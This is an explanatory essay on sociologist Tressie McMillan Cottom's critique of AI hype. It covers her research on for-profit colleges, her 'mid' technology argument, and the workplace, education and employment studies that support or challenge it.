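# Tressie McMillan Cottom's sociological critique of AI hype

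## Her research on colleges, technology and inequality before AI

Tressie McMillan Cottom is an American sociologist and New York Times columnist who criticizes the claims companies and commentators make for artificial intelligence. She argues that generative AI, the software behind tools like ChatGPT, is a mediocre technology, and that the excitement around it weakens the institutions that train experts. In her view, talk of an inevitable AI future serves people who already hold power. She came to AI after a decade of work on for-profit colleges, student debt and race in the internet economy, and her later arguments draw heavily on that work.

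She earned her doctorate in sociology at Emory University in 2015 and taught at Virginia Commonwealth University before moving to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. There she is a principal investigator at the Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life (CITAP), which studies how media and information systems affect society. CITAP's profile *Tressie McMillan Cottom* lists a 2020 MacArthur Fellowship, and the National Humanities Center's *Tressie McMillan Cottom* gives her title in 2025–26 as Professor of Information and Library Science. On July 1, 2026, the university merged its School of Information and Library Science (SILS) and School of Data Science and Society to form the School of Data and Information Sciences. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Collaboration is key for Carolina's newest school*, published that day, calls her a CITAP principal investigator who "taught at SILS"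 and gives her no title in the new school, so "CITAP principal investigator" is the safest description of her current position.

### *Lower Ed* and the education gospel

McMillan Cottom's first book, *Lower Ed* (2017), grew out of her dissertation. She asked why so many people borrowed heavily to attend for-profit colleges, which owners or shareholders run as businesses, when these schools cost more than public colleges and did less for their students. For-profit colleges enrolled 4.5 percent of American students beyond high school in the fall of 2000 and 11.5 percent in 2010, according to the Harvard economist Claudia Goldin, who reviewed the book in *Paying More for Less* (2018). McMillan Cottom had worked as an enrollment officer at two such schools. For the book, she interviewed 109 students, read the companies' filings to financial regulators and went through enrollment at nine colleges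 as a prospective student.

Her explanation starts with employers, who used to train people on the job but increasingly expected workers to arrive with credentials and to keep adding new ones. In *The Coded Language of For-Profit Colleges*, an extract from the book, she compares a credential to an insurance policy, because the less secure people feel, the more they will pay for protection against low wages and unemployment. Poor people, single parents, African Americans and the working class were the least likely to have credentials already. One of her examples is a bank call center in Charlotte, North Carolina, which offered classes from the for-profit Strayer University on site. Tuition assistance covered the cost, but workers who left the company within two years had to pay it back.

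McMillan Cottom argues that people looked to colleges for protection not only because they felt insecure but also because they believed in the education gospel, the idea that more education is the answer to individual and national economic problems. In NPR's *To This Scholar, For-Profit Colleges Are Lower Ed* (2017), she credits the phrase to W. Norton Grubb and Marvin Lazerson, whom she calls economists. The education historian Sherman Dorn noted in *Credentialism and its discontents* that Lazerson is a historian. Dorn thought the error worth correcting because the idea describes a historical change, in which Americans came to credit schooling with almost magical powers to solve social problems. McMillan Cottom does not object to valuing education, but in Fresh Air's *How For-Profit Colleges Sell 'Risky Education' To The Most Vulnerable*, a 2017 radio interview, she complained that the gospel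 makes no distinction between "good education and risky education". Without that distinction, schools can easily sell risky programs to people who have never heard that a school could leave them worse off.

The colleges had financial reasons to seek out these students. From the mid-1990s, shareholder-owned corporations moved into a field of small local schools, and their shareholders expected profits to grow every quarter. Tuition was the colleges' only revenue, so they tended to set it near the maximum that students could borrow from the federal government. She told Fresh Air that their credentials cost, on average, 30 to 40 percent more than the same ones at a public college. Because federal aid is means-tested, the poorest students can borrow the most. Congress designed the rule to widen poor students' choices, but it also made them the most lucrative recruits. Women of color, who are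 over-represented among the poor, were the most exposed to this recruitment.

In an extract from *Lower Ed* published by the Century Foundation, McMillan Cottom describes enrolling Jason, a newly married man in his early twenties, at the "Technical College" where she was a recruiter. He picked the technology program because he always upgraded his phone. He barely passed an entrance test that he could retake as often as he liked, and she praised him for passing, as her training required. He toured the campus, paid the fee, took the test and enrolled in one appointment, but his aid did not cover the tuition. His options were to pay about $400 a month, which he and his wife could not afford, or to ask an elderly aunt on Social Security to co-sign a loan. McMillan Cottom's supervisor pressed her to get the aunt's details. "We sold, we didn't counsel," she writes. Recruits who came with their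 parents were given a brochure and quickly sent away, because parents asked about details. She decided to quit in the spring of 2008, when a company director announced that the college would offer its own loans to students like Jason.

McMillan Cottom put the completion rate at for-profit colleges at 30 to 40 percent, and conceded that poor students have trouble completing degrees wherever they enroll. But students who drop out of a for-profit college tend to have more debt than those who leave a public one, and their credits are harder to transfer, so going back often means enrolling at another for-profit. Some of the students she met were close to the federal lifetime borrowing limit, then about $135,000. Dorn describes the arrangement as a way to privatize the pain of economic dislocation, with anxious workers taking the risk of the loan and the college taking the immediate profit.

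McMillan Cottom spends much of the book arguing against the idea that the students chose badly. Her best evidence is a Facebook group called Sisters Working to Achieve Greatness, whose members were Black women, mostly pursuing doctorates at online for-profit programs. Almost all of them already had traditional degrees, so ignorance of college cannot explain why they enrolled. They needed another credential to protect their standing at work and could not afford to stop working to get it. In her account, the public then blames such people for following the education gospel. The arrangement benefited employers, who passed on the cost of training; politicians, who could point to a retraining policy; and traditional colleges, which avoided the students who were most expensive to teach. *All Credentials Aren't Created Equal*, a review in the sociology magazine *Contexts*, stresses her view that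 "we are all complicit" in preaching the gospel, including her fellow professors at respectable universities.

Her view of the sector is mixed. She thought her work at a cosmetology school was defensible because the certificate led to a state license, which led to cleaner and steadier work than waitressing.

Goldin accepts much of this but disputes the remedy. She and her colleagues had followed a large sample of students for six years after they entered college. For-profit students moved through short certificate programs faster than equivalent students at community colleges. But in bachelor's programs, the for-profits graduated fewer equivalent students than public four-year colleges did, and left them with far more debt. These findings fit McMillan Cottom's own split between the cosmetology school and the Technical College rather well. Goldin also complains that McMillan Cottom understated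 how much data existed and never asked her 109 interviewees what they had learned in class.

McMillan Cottom and Goldin disagree most over what would help. McMillan Cottom wants secure jobs, a stronger safety net and free or nearly free public college. Goldin answers that community college is already nearly free for most needy students, and that they lack guidance and open places in classes. McMillan Cottom also doubts that better job-placement figures would have changed her interviewees' decisions. But they also said they had not understood their debt, and Goldin proposes a cooling-off period with independent counseling after a student signs. The book's evidence seems to favor Goldin on this point, because a cooling-off period would interrupt the enrollment process McMillan Cottom describes, which took about two weeks from first phone call to first class and steered recruits past every chance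 to reconsider.

McMillan Cottom's interviews are good evidence of why particular people enrolled, but they cannot show how much of the sector's national growth came from bad jobs and how much from easy federal money. The for-profit share of enrollment fell back to 8 percent by 2015, which Goldin links to criticism and federal investigations. McMillan Cottom told NPR that people gave too much credit to students "wising up", that regulation had become expensive for the companies, and that demand would persist as long as incomes stayed unstable. Unemployment also fell in those years, so the enrollment figures cannot separate the effect of weaker demand from that of tighter rules.

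### Platforms and predatory inclusion

McMillan Cottom had already begun studying technology through her work on online degrees, and in 2020 she widened her argument to the whole internet economy. In *Where Platform Capitalism and Racial Capitalism Meet*, an article in the journal *Sociology of Race and Ethnicity*, she urges scholars of race to treat internet technologies as central to how the economy works. Platform capitalism is business built on digital intermediaries such as Uber, Upwork or Instacart, which connect buyers with sellers and control the connection. Racial capitalism is the idea that capitalism profits from the weaker position of some racial groups and often deepens that inequality. On this view, the prejudices of an app's designers are only a small part of the problem, because a company can profit from racial inequality simply by building its business on workers or customers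 who have few alternatives.

The article describes two ways this happens online, one of which she calls "obfuscation as privatization". The sociologist Iga Kozlowska, who worked on Microsoft's Ethics & Society team, explains it in *The Sociology of Race and Digital Society* (2021). A platform puts a screen between the worker and the customer. The company collects the data on their dealings and withholds it, citing trade secrets or security. Relationships that outsiders could once observe, at least in part, become private commercial property. This secrecy protects the product from competitors, but it also makes unequal treatment hard to prove. A researcher who suspected that an app sent Black drivers worse-paid trips, for example, would need records that only the company holds.

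She calls the other "exclusion by inclusion". It works through predatory inclusion, which means giving an excluded group access to a good on terms that harm or exploit the group. Her definition, which Kozlowska quotes, refers to "including marginalized consumer-citizens into ostensibly democratizing mobility schemes on extractive terms". A mobility scheme is anything that promises to improve people's social or economic position. Janet, one of the women from the Facebook group in *Lower Ed*, is an example. She was 35 and studying for a doctorate at an online for-profit program, which admitted her and let her keep working, as few traditional programs would have done. She also reached her borrowing limit, with more than $100,000 in student loans, for a degree from a kind of school that employers tend to discount. The program's price and the degree's doubtful value harmed her, even if nobody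 lied to her.

The concept is easy to apply too broadly, because almost any bad deal that a poor person accepts could qualify. Kozlowska applies it to gig work, where people who cannot live on a regular job earn extra money without benefits and with little control over their schedules. Whether that counts as predatory depends partly on what those workers would otherwise have had. Goldin's comparison of equivalent students provides that baseline for degrees. Gig work would need its own comparison, and the answer could well differ between someone supplementing a salary and someone with no other income.

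The book and the article suggest examining any technology that promises opportunity by asking who buys it, who bears its cost, and which institution it replaces. McMillan Cottom does not present this as a formal method, but her analysis of for-profit colleges follows it closely. Students signed the contracts, while the federal government advanced nearly all the money and employers sometimes arranged the classes. The cost fell on borrowers, and on taxpayers when borrowers defaulted. The colleges stood in for on-the-job training and, more loosely, for the unions and public programs that might have made work less precarious. The last question matters most to her, because a poor substitute looks generous to people who have forgotten what it replaced. In November 2024, a podcast episode built around an interview with her, the Center for Mark Twain Studies' *The Education Gospel, Enshittify.edu,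 & The Expansion of Lower Ed*, discussed the spread of the for-profit model into nonprofit colleges, which by then were also deciding what to do about AI.

### Her statements on AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request, using patterns learned from large amounts of human work. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made this kind of software familiar to the general public. AI hype means claims about AI that spread because they are compelling, whether or not they are accurate. A hyped claim can be true, so showing that it was good for somebody's business is not enough to refute it.

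McMillan Cottom has made five main public statements on the subject:

- **December 2022:** a New York Times column on ChatGPT, reprinted as *Writers and Machine in the Era of AI*, on why fluent machine prose has no real voice.
- **March 2025:** the column *The Tech Fantasy That Powers A.I. Is Running on Fumes*, in which she calls AI "mid".
- **Late 2025:** a public conversation with the writer Jason Reynolds, covered in Futurism's *Crimes of the Future*, in which she urges people to refuse the idea that the future is already settled.
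- **June 2026:** a column on AI and political power, a combination she named "data politics" that year.
- **August 2026:** a further column on the same theme.

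## What she means by calling AI "mid"

McMillan Cottom published her first column on ChatGPT in The New York Times on December 20, 2022, about three weeks after the tool's release. Its original title was "Human This Christmas", according to a San José State University reading list (SJSU, 2023). She thought the tool was good enough that professors could not say whether using it counted as cheating, since it did not copy its paragraphs and could insert citations, accurate or not. Like many students' essays, the ChatGPT essays she read made little argument, but they were recognizable by their correct grammar.

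McMillan Cottom complained that ChatGPT's essays were "so competent and yet so very empty". She defines voice as "a relationship between the reader, the world and the writer", and she thinks ChatGPT can only mimic the writer. It can arrange words that get a predictable response, but there is nobody behind the words who has lived through anything or wants anything from the reader. She compares the essays to a Pentatonix song she heard in a grocery store, which seemed to have all the notes in the right places but was still "technical holiday music" to her.

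Better AI prose could not refute this, because her definition of voice requires a living writer. If a reader mistook a machine's essay for a person's, she could answer that the reader was wrong to think it had a voice. Her forecast in the same column is easier to test. She writes that new technologies go through a hype cycle: "They promise; we fear; they catch hold; they under-deliver." People then "right-size" them, keeping them for whatever they turn out to do well. Twenty-seven months later, she argued that AI was under-delivering.

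### The 2025 column

The New York Times published "The Tech Fantasy That Powers A.I. Is Running on Fumes" on March 29, 2025, and The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted it a few days later. In it, McMillan Cottom says that she is "far from a Luddite" and that she recognizes mid technology because she uses so much new technology.

She starts with everyday uses of AI, such as writing meal plans, warning people that their calendars are too full and drafting emails that nobody wants. She complains that even enthusiastic papers on white-collar work offer nothing more exciting than a brief that takes two hours to write instead of two days. She supports this claim about typical use with examples and her own experience, not survey data.

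Next she compares AI with earlier technologies that came with similar promises. Stores said self-checkout would be seamless, but cashiers are still better at the job. Airport facial recognition has not shortened security lines. She makes the same point about online courses. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a sales pitch, but it depends on which technologies she picks. In the same column she recalls that universities helped Zoom overtake Skype and helped Apple when its sales were weak. She mentions Zoom and Apple to show that new technology reaches campuses early, but neither fizzled.

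She also concedes that some uses of AI are better than mediocre. It "can save lives", she writes, and it has helped people produce medical protocols and spot patterns in radiology scans. But reading a scan faster helps a patient only if a doctor can act on the result, and analyzing experimental data faster helps a scientist only if they can check the analysis. She concludes that AI's "most revolutionary potential is helping experts apply their expertise better and faster". Her objection is that its most valuable uses require trained people, while its promoters promise that fewer will be needed.

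Her last premise explains why a mediocre technology attracts so much money and attention. "Hype isn't held to account for being accurate, only for being compelling," she writes. Universities and investors can act on a promise, and may even cut jobs, long before anyone knows whether it is true.

"Mid" is slang for mediocre. McMillan Cottom gives no one-line definition, but her examples support a fairly exact one: a mid technology promises transformation and delivers modest changes to existing tasks. By this definition, a tool that drafts routine letters is mid if its maker promised to reinvent work, but not if its maker promised only routine letters. She adds that mid technologies tend to justify smaller staffs, though she treats this as a shared trait and not as what makes them mid. She also limits her judgment to current AI, with phrases such as "for now" and "AI as we know it".

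### Useless, normal and so-so technology

Calling AI "mid" is a milder charge than calling it "useless", because a useless technology would do nothing for the radiologist. People also confuse "mid" with two ideas from other scholars, one of which she cites.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) propose treating AI as a tool like earlier ones, not as something close to a new species. Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton, where Sayash Kapoor was a doctoral student. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how people should treat it. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, and Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, stresses that they never called AI boring or unimportant.

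Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing something and getting people to use it well. In slides based on their essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as a large language model, from the products people build with it, such as a code editor. Early adoption and a longer period of adaptation follow. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model cannot show whether a product is useful. McMillan Cottom would probably agree with most of this, but she expects a different outcome. In a better political climate, she writes, AI would find a niche, as classroom television did, and Americans would mostly forget that it had promised to transform their lives. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, AI could look mid for years and still change the economy profoundly, as electricity did.

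So-so technology is an economic term with a narrower meaning. In *Automation and New Tasks*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) use it for automation that replaces workers while raising productivity only a little. They describe two opposing effects of automation. Under the displacement effect, workers lose the tasks that a machine takes over. Under the productivity effect, the machine may lower costs, so that the business can cut prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks that remain. A so-so technology displaces workers as much as a brilliant one does but raises productivity too little to make up for it, so Acemoglu and Restrepo consider it the greater threat to jobs and wages.

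Suppose making a firm's product takes 100 tasks, each costing $10 in wages, and machines take over 20 of them. Workers lose $200 in wages whatever the machines cost, and the firm saves that $200 minus the cost of the machines.

| | Machine costs $9 a task | Machine costs $2 a task |
|---|---|---|
| Wages before automation | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Wages for the 80 remaining tasks | $800 | $800 |
| Cost of the 20 machine tasks | $180 | $40 |
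| Firm's saving | $20 | $160 |
| Wages lost | $200 | $200 |
| Wages regained if prices fall | about $16 | about $152 |

The last row shows what happens if the firm passes its whole saving on to customers, who go on spending $1,000 in total. With the $9 machine, the product now costs $980, so customers buy about 2 percent more of it, which restores about $16 in wages. With the $2 machine, it costs $840, so they buy about 19 percent more, which restores about $152. The workers lose wages overall in both cases, but they lose much more with the worse machine. The firm would have to sell 25 percent more than before to restore all $200.

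McMillan Cottom defines so-so technologies loosely, as "fizzles" that change some jobs, seem nifty for a while and then fade into the background or become annoying. The description fits self-checkout, one of Acemoglu's examples, but it leaves out the comparison between work lost and productivity gained. A gadget that fizzles without replacing anyone is not so-so in the economists' sense, and neither is a tool that drafts pointless emails if the same person would otherwise have written them.

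A tool can also be mid without being so-so. If a brief that took two eight-hour days now takes two hours, the lawyer is working eight times as fast. McMillan Cottom treats this as an unexciting improvement to an existing task, which makes it mid. But if the brief is as good as before, the productivity gain is large, and Acemoglu and Restrepo would have no reason to call the tool so-so.

Acemoglu's work does support her on hype. Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* reports his view that hype leads companies to overestimate the benefits of automation and so to automate too much. His example is Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which caused delays and malfunctions and which Elon Musk later called a mistake. Companies also buy so-so technology because it shifts work onto customers, because they do not bear the social cost of displacing workers,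 or because they hope to gather data and improve the product later. That hope is sometimes reasonable. Acemoglu himself expects self-checkout to become efficient within 10 or 15 years, once the machines can read a whole cart. Presumably technology that Cottom calls mid can improve too.

### What AI can do

McMillan Cottom's 2025 picture of what AI can do is out of date, because AI has since made bigger advances than helping people email more. In July 2025, four months after her column, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced that their models had earned gold-medal scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, by solving five of the six problems. Results in mathematics and software have gone further in 2026.

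Her premise about experts has held up better than her examples. An AI's high score on set problems does not show that an untrained person could choose a useful question or check the answer. It is also weak evidence of whether AI has improved an ordinary office worker's day, which was her main subject.

### Everyday use and economic effect

The evidence on ordinary use is mixed, though AI has certainly spread quickly. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay for the newsletter Transformer, points out that people adopted ChatGPT faster than any earlier consumer technology and that the AI labs' revenues have grown five- to tenfold a year. He also cites the American Association of Political Consultants, which found that 44 percent of Republican consultants and 28 percent of Democratic ones use AI daily for work. People evidently find the tools worth using or paying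 for, but these figures don't measure how much their work improves. The daily users could include a consultant who merely sends more fundraising emails, which McMillan Cottom would call a mid use of AI.

Companies have been slower to see a financial return. In its 2025 survey *The State of AI*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that only a minority of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. That result counts companies, so it does not show how much the successful ones gained.

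A rough calculation shows how much time AI would have to save to make a noticeable difference in national productivity figures. Suppose one employee in six saved seven hours in a 40-hour week and spent them on equally productive work. That would save nearly 3 percent of all hours worked. Spread over three years, it would add close to one percentage point a year to productivity growth, enough to notice. If the same employees saved only one hour a week, the gain would be about 0.14 points a year, which other influences on productivity could easily mask.

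Wide use with little effect on most companies' profits fits McMillan Cottom's description of modest changes to existing tasks. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account equally well, because they expect a long delay between a capable model and a changed economy. The difference should show as businesses reorganize around AI. If profits and productivity stay flat even among the heaviest users, "mid" will look right, but if they climb, the thin returns so far will look like the early years of a normal technology. Her 2022 forecast is also unsettled. AI has plainly caught hold, but whether it has under-delivered depends on whether one judges it by its results in mathematics or by its effect on profits.

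### The dispute over the left and AI

In early 2026, several writers accused the American left of refusing to take AI seriously. In an essay for Transformer, Kagan-Kans quotes left-wing magazines that described chatbots as machines that merely predict the next word. He traces this view to the linguist Emily Bender, who holds that software trained only on the form of language cannot, in principle, learn meaning. Kagan-Kans objects that this is a philosophical definition, which no improvement in the software could change, and that readers mistake it for a finding about what AI can do. He also notes that in fall 2025 the magazine *N+1* predicted that AI's progress would stall, weeks before the release of three much stronger models.

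Ross Douthat, a conservative colleague of McMillan Cottom's at the Times, makes a similar complaint in *The left need sharper AI politics* (2026). He describes a progressive "dismissiveness of AI capacity" that has lost touch with the pace of the technology. He finds it odd that the same people warn that plutocrats and fascists will use these supposedly useless tools to oppress everyone.

Both criticize a wider group without naming McMillan Cottom, and Kagan-Kans even counts The New York Times among the outlets more open to different views of AI. Some of what they say still applies to her. No better chatbot could overturn her 2022 account of voice, and the same is true of Bender's account of meaning. Her 2025 column differs because it is about results, which can change. Douthat's description also comes fairly close to her position, except that she never calls AI useless.

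The claims that bosses will replace workers with AI and that AI cannot do the work, which Kagan-Kans finds contradictory, can both be true if a machine only has to be slightly cheaper than a worker, or if a manager only has to believe that it is. The $9 machine in the example above costs workers $200 in wages for a saving of $20. McMillan Cottom makes the political version of this point when she calls mid technology "an anti-labor hammer" in the wrong hands. Her argument about labor could therefore hold even if she were wrong about how good AI is, though a better machine would call for a different remedy.

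The technology writer Brian Merchant answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, successful local campaigns against data centers, and public support for the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. This is a good answer to the charge that the left has no influence, but it does less to show that the left understands the technology, since a movement can win an argument with a poor account of its subject. In a conversation for the Carnegie Endowment, Merchant said he would not go so far as to call AI "not useful", and he accepted that it can write code.

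Catherine Bracy, who works on technology policy at the California advocacy group TechEquity, mostly sides with the critics. But in *The Critics are Right*, she argues that whether AI is overrated "doesn't really matter", at least politically, because it is already reshaping society. She worries that people who dismiss AI cannot also persuade the public that it matters. She thinks the left talks too much about governance and corporate power and too little about what it means to be human when machines can imitate people. McMillan Cottom had written about that question in a 2022 column about Christmas music.

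## Education, work and the idea of expertise without experts

The second half of McMillan Cottom's March 2025 column is about where experts come from. It starts with a post on the social network Bluesky in which, by her account, the billionaire investor Mark Cuban compared a worker with "zero education" who uses AI with a skilled worker who does not. The uneducated worker learns to ask the right questions and is often more productive. McMillan Cottom answers that "asking the right questions requires the opposite of having zero education". Someone who knows nothing about tax law, for instance, could ask a chatbot how to lower a tax bill, but would not know which details to give it or whether its advice was legal.

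She calls the hope behind Cuban's example "expertise without experts". Employers would get expert decisions without the schools, degrees and jobs that form experts.

"AI is a parasite," McMillan Cottom writes, and its host is the whole system in which people learn. AI speeds up some of the decisions trained people make, and it can coexist with that system "as long as the parasite does not starve its host". But AI's promoters sell it as a way to save money on teachers, degrees and workers. A university or company that makes those cuts may, some years later, have too few people who can check what the AI produces.

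McMillan Cottom treats creating expertise and certifying it as the work of the same institutions, but her own research on for-profit colleges gives a reason to separate the two. Many of those colleges promised more from their credentials than they delivered, so Cuban has some reason to doubt that a degree proves skill. Her reply to him still holds if people need someone to train them, but an employer could do that as easily as a college.

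### Cheating, peer review and MOOCs

McMillan Cottom's evidence comes mostly from universities. She says that academics welcomed AI at first and then ran into cheating. She saw internet ads for tools that would transcribe a lecture, predict the test questions and write the assigned paper. Professors were alarmed, but before long the usual advice to them was to accept AI, make their courses cheat-proof and use it for some of their own work. Every academic friend of hers, she writes, has since seen a letter of recommendation or a peer review that AI had obviously written. Peer review exists so that researchers judge each other's work before a journal publishes it. AI defeats that purpose by letting a reviewer produce a judgment without reading the paper.

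Her friends' experience shows that this happens, but not how often. The worry about cheating has firmer support. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, an early study of university courses, warned that students complete many assignments at home without supervision, where AI can do the work for them. It recommended returning to supervised exams in courses that test factual knowledge, and designing assignments in other courses on the assumption that students will use AI. This advice combined the alarm and the acceptance that McMillan Cottom describes as separate stages.

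She had seen universities change their minds like this in the 2010s, over massive open online courses (MOOCs). Promoters said one expert could teach tens of thousands of people, so universities would need fewer professors. McMillan Cottom thinks MOOCs failed because "receiving information is not the same as developing the facility to use it". She says that universities cut experts anyway and that most of those experts have not come back.

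The low completion rates of MOOCs fit the first part of this history. Her claim about staffing is harder to accept, because she gives no figures and universities had other reasons to cut costs after the 2008 recession. A fair test would compare departments that adopted MOOCs with similar ones that did not. If she is right, the case is a serious warning, because the jobs did not return after the technology faded.

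### What happened when beginners got AI

The best-known workplace study of generative AI seems at first to favor Cuban. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Their employer gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The gradual rollout let the economists compare agents who had the tool with those who did not. On average, the tool helped agents resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth saw no significant gain in speed and a slight fall in quality.

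McMillan Cottom was wrong, at least in this job, to expect experts to benefit most. New agents who had the tool from the start resolved more than three problems an hour after five months, while agents who never had it reached about 2.5 after eight to ten months. That is close to what Cuban described, although managers decided who got the tool, and the agents they chose were already somewhat better on average.

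McMillan Cottom could use the same study to support her argument. The tool's maker built it on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on the agents' past chats, giving extra weight to those of the top performers. Beginners were therefore drawing on the expertise of their more skilled colleagues, so her parasite metaphor fits the tool rather well. The best agents also followed its suggestions increasingly often, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond warn that if top agents contribute fewer original replies, later versions of the tool could be worse at solving new problems, though they saw no such decline during the study.

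They also found signs that agents learned from the tool and didn't merely rely on it. When technical failures cut off the suggestions, agents who had used it for a few months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Only agents who had followed its advice closely showed this improvement, and the estimates are rough because failures were rare. The agents also had ordinary training, including weekly sessions with a manager, so even the least skilled were far from "zero education".

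Other workplaces have had less success with AI. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer-service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but customers were no less likely to return to customer service within three days. The tool also disrupted the work of top performers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an experiment in which management consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19 percent less likely to reach a correct solution. Current models would handle many tasks that GPT-4 could not, but users still need to know when a task is beyond a model's abilities, and that takes the kind of expertise McMillan Cottom has in mind.

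### Does AI help people learn?

McMillan Cottom writes that learning "resists efficiency" and that AI cannot replace it. Early support for her view came from a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, students heard a lecture, practiced, and then took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes, another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers.

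Students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group in practice but 17 percent lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher in practice and about the same on the exam. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that most GPT Base users asked for the answer and copied it, though it was correct only 51 percent of the time. They also believed they had learned as much as everyone else. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but a student who copies a correct answer still skips the practice.

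*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by the physics lecturer Gregory Kestin and colleagues, reports a Harvard trial with a very different result. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) gives the sample as 194 undergraduates. Each studied one topic in class and another with an AI tutor. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. The experiment covered only two lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow, and tested students right afterward. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning resists efficiency.

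Kestin's AI tutor study is easier to reconcile with McMillan Cottom's view that AI needs experts. Kestin's team gave the tutor the correct solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time and to encourage students to try each problem first. Kestin told KQED that the result was not "an argument for replacing any human interaction".

The largest trial so far also relied on teachers. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. They asked instructors to design their own AI tools, such as practice tutors and role-playing exercises, and randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or a term later. On exams without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student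 to about the 60th or 63rd percentile. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect could be much smaller. Students' engagement and satisfaction did not measurably change. Li and colleagues mention that universities had recently expressed alarm about AI and learning, so the turn to acceptance that McMillan Cottom complained of in 2025 was not complete.

She would have more trouble with a study that used ChatGPT without modification. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of the sessions allowed AI and provided ChatGPT. On a test without AI, students from those sessions scored 0.28 standard deviations higher, and a week later they were still ahead by 0.21. The gains faded for the small minority who had AI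 do the writing. But participants worked under supervision and could not leave early, so they had little reason to rush.

Teenagers have good reason to rush their homework. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) used 30 months of records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. Within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. About four in five AI users finished so fast, and with such high marks, that they had probably handed the work to AI. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams.

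This study was observational and relied on students' own reports of when they had started using AI, and some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. But the pattern matches the Turkish trial, and together the studies suggest that AI helps students who keep doing the work and harms those who let it do the work for them. McMillan Cottom is right that AI cannot learn for someone, but it can help them learn more quickly.

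None of these trials tests Cuban's prediction, because all the students had teachers and years of prior schooling. Contractor and Reyes mention two studies of workers that come closer, but their results conflict. In one, adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI. In the other, senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant did better in later work without it, but junior lawyers did not.

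### Fewer workers and the DOGE example

McMillan Cottom extends her argument from education to work, claiming that mid technologies "justify employing fewer people" and leave the remaining workers to do more with less. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project under Elon Musk. She writes that DOGE had "reportedly considered using AI to help it find waste". She argues that AI cannot settle what counts as waste, because that is a matter of opinion, but it can produce numbers for someone who has already decided to make cuts.

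This could happen without anyone faking a result. Suppose an official wants to cut a fifth of 1,000 jobs and asks an AI system to score each job from 0 to 100 for how necessary it is. The official can then call every job below 40 wasteful or, if that cuts too few, every job below 50. The scores look objective, but the official chose both the question and the cutoff.

The column offers little evidence about DOGE itself. It relies on reports that DOGE had considered using AI, so it shows how AI could serve a cost-cutter but not that AI determined any particular cut. McMillan Cottom's point about motive has some support from the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), which notes that employers sometimes use AI adoption as a cover for layoffs they are making for other reasons.

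### Young workers

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from a Stanford study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records to track American employment since ChatGPT's release. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. The economists found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

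Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than firing those they had. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in those that depend on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Employment has grown for experienced workers in jobs that depend more on practice and mentoring.

If AI is the cause, this is the best evidence for McMillan Cottom's image of a starving host. Experienced workers started in entry-level jobs, where they learned things that AI cannot easily reproduce. A company that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of experienced workers. McMillan Cottom wrote about universities and degrees, but the damage may be starting with entry-level jobs.

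Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen do not claim that AI caused the gap. It persists when they leave out technology companies and adjust for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Part of the gap began before AI was widely used, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data.

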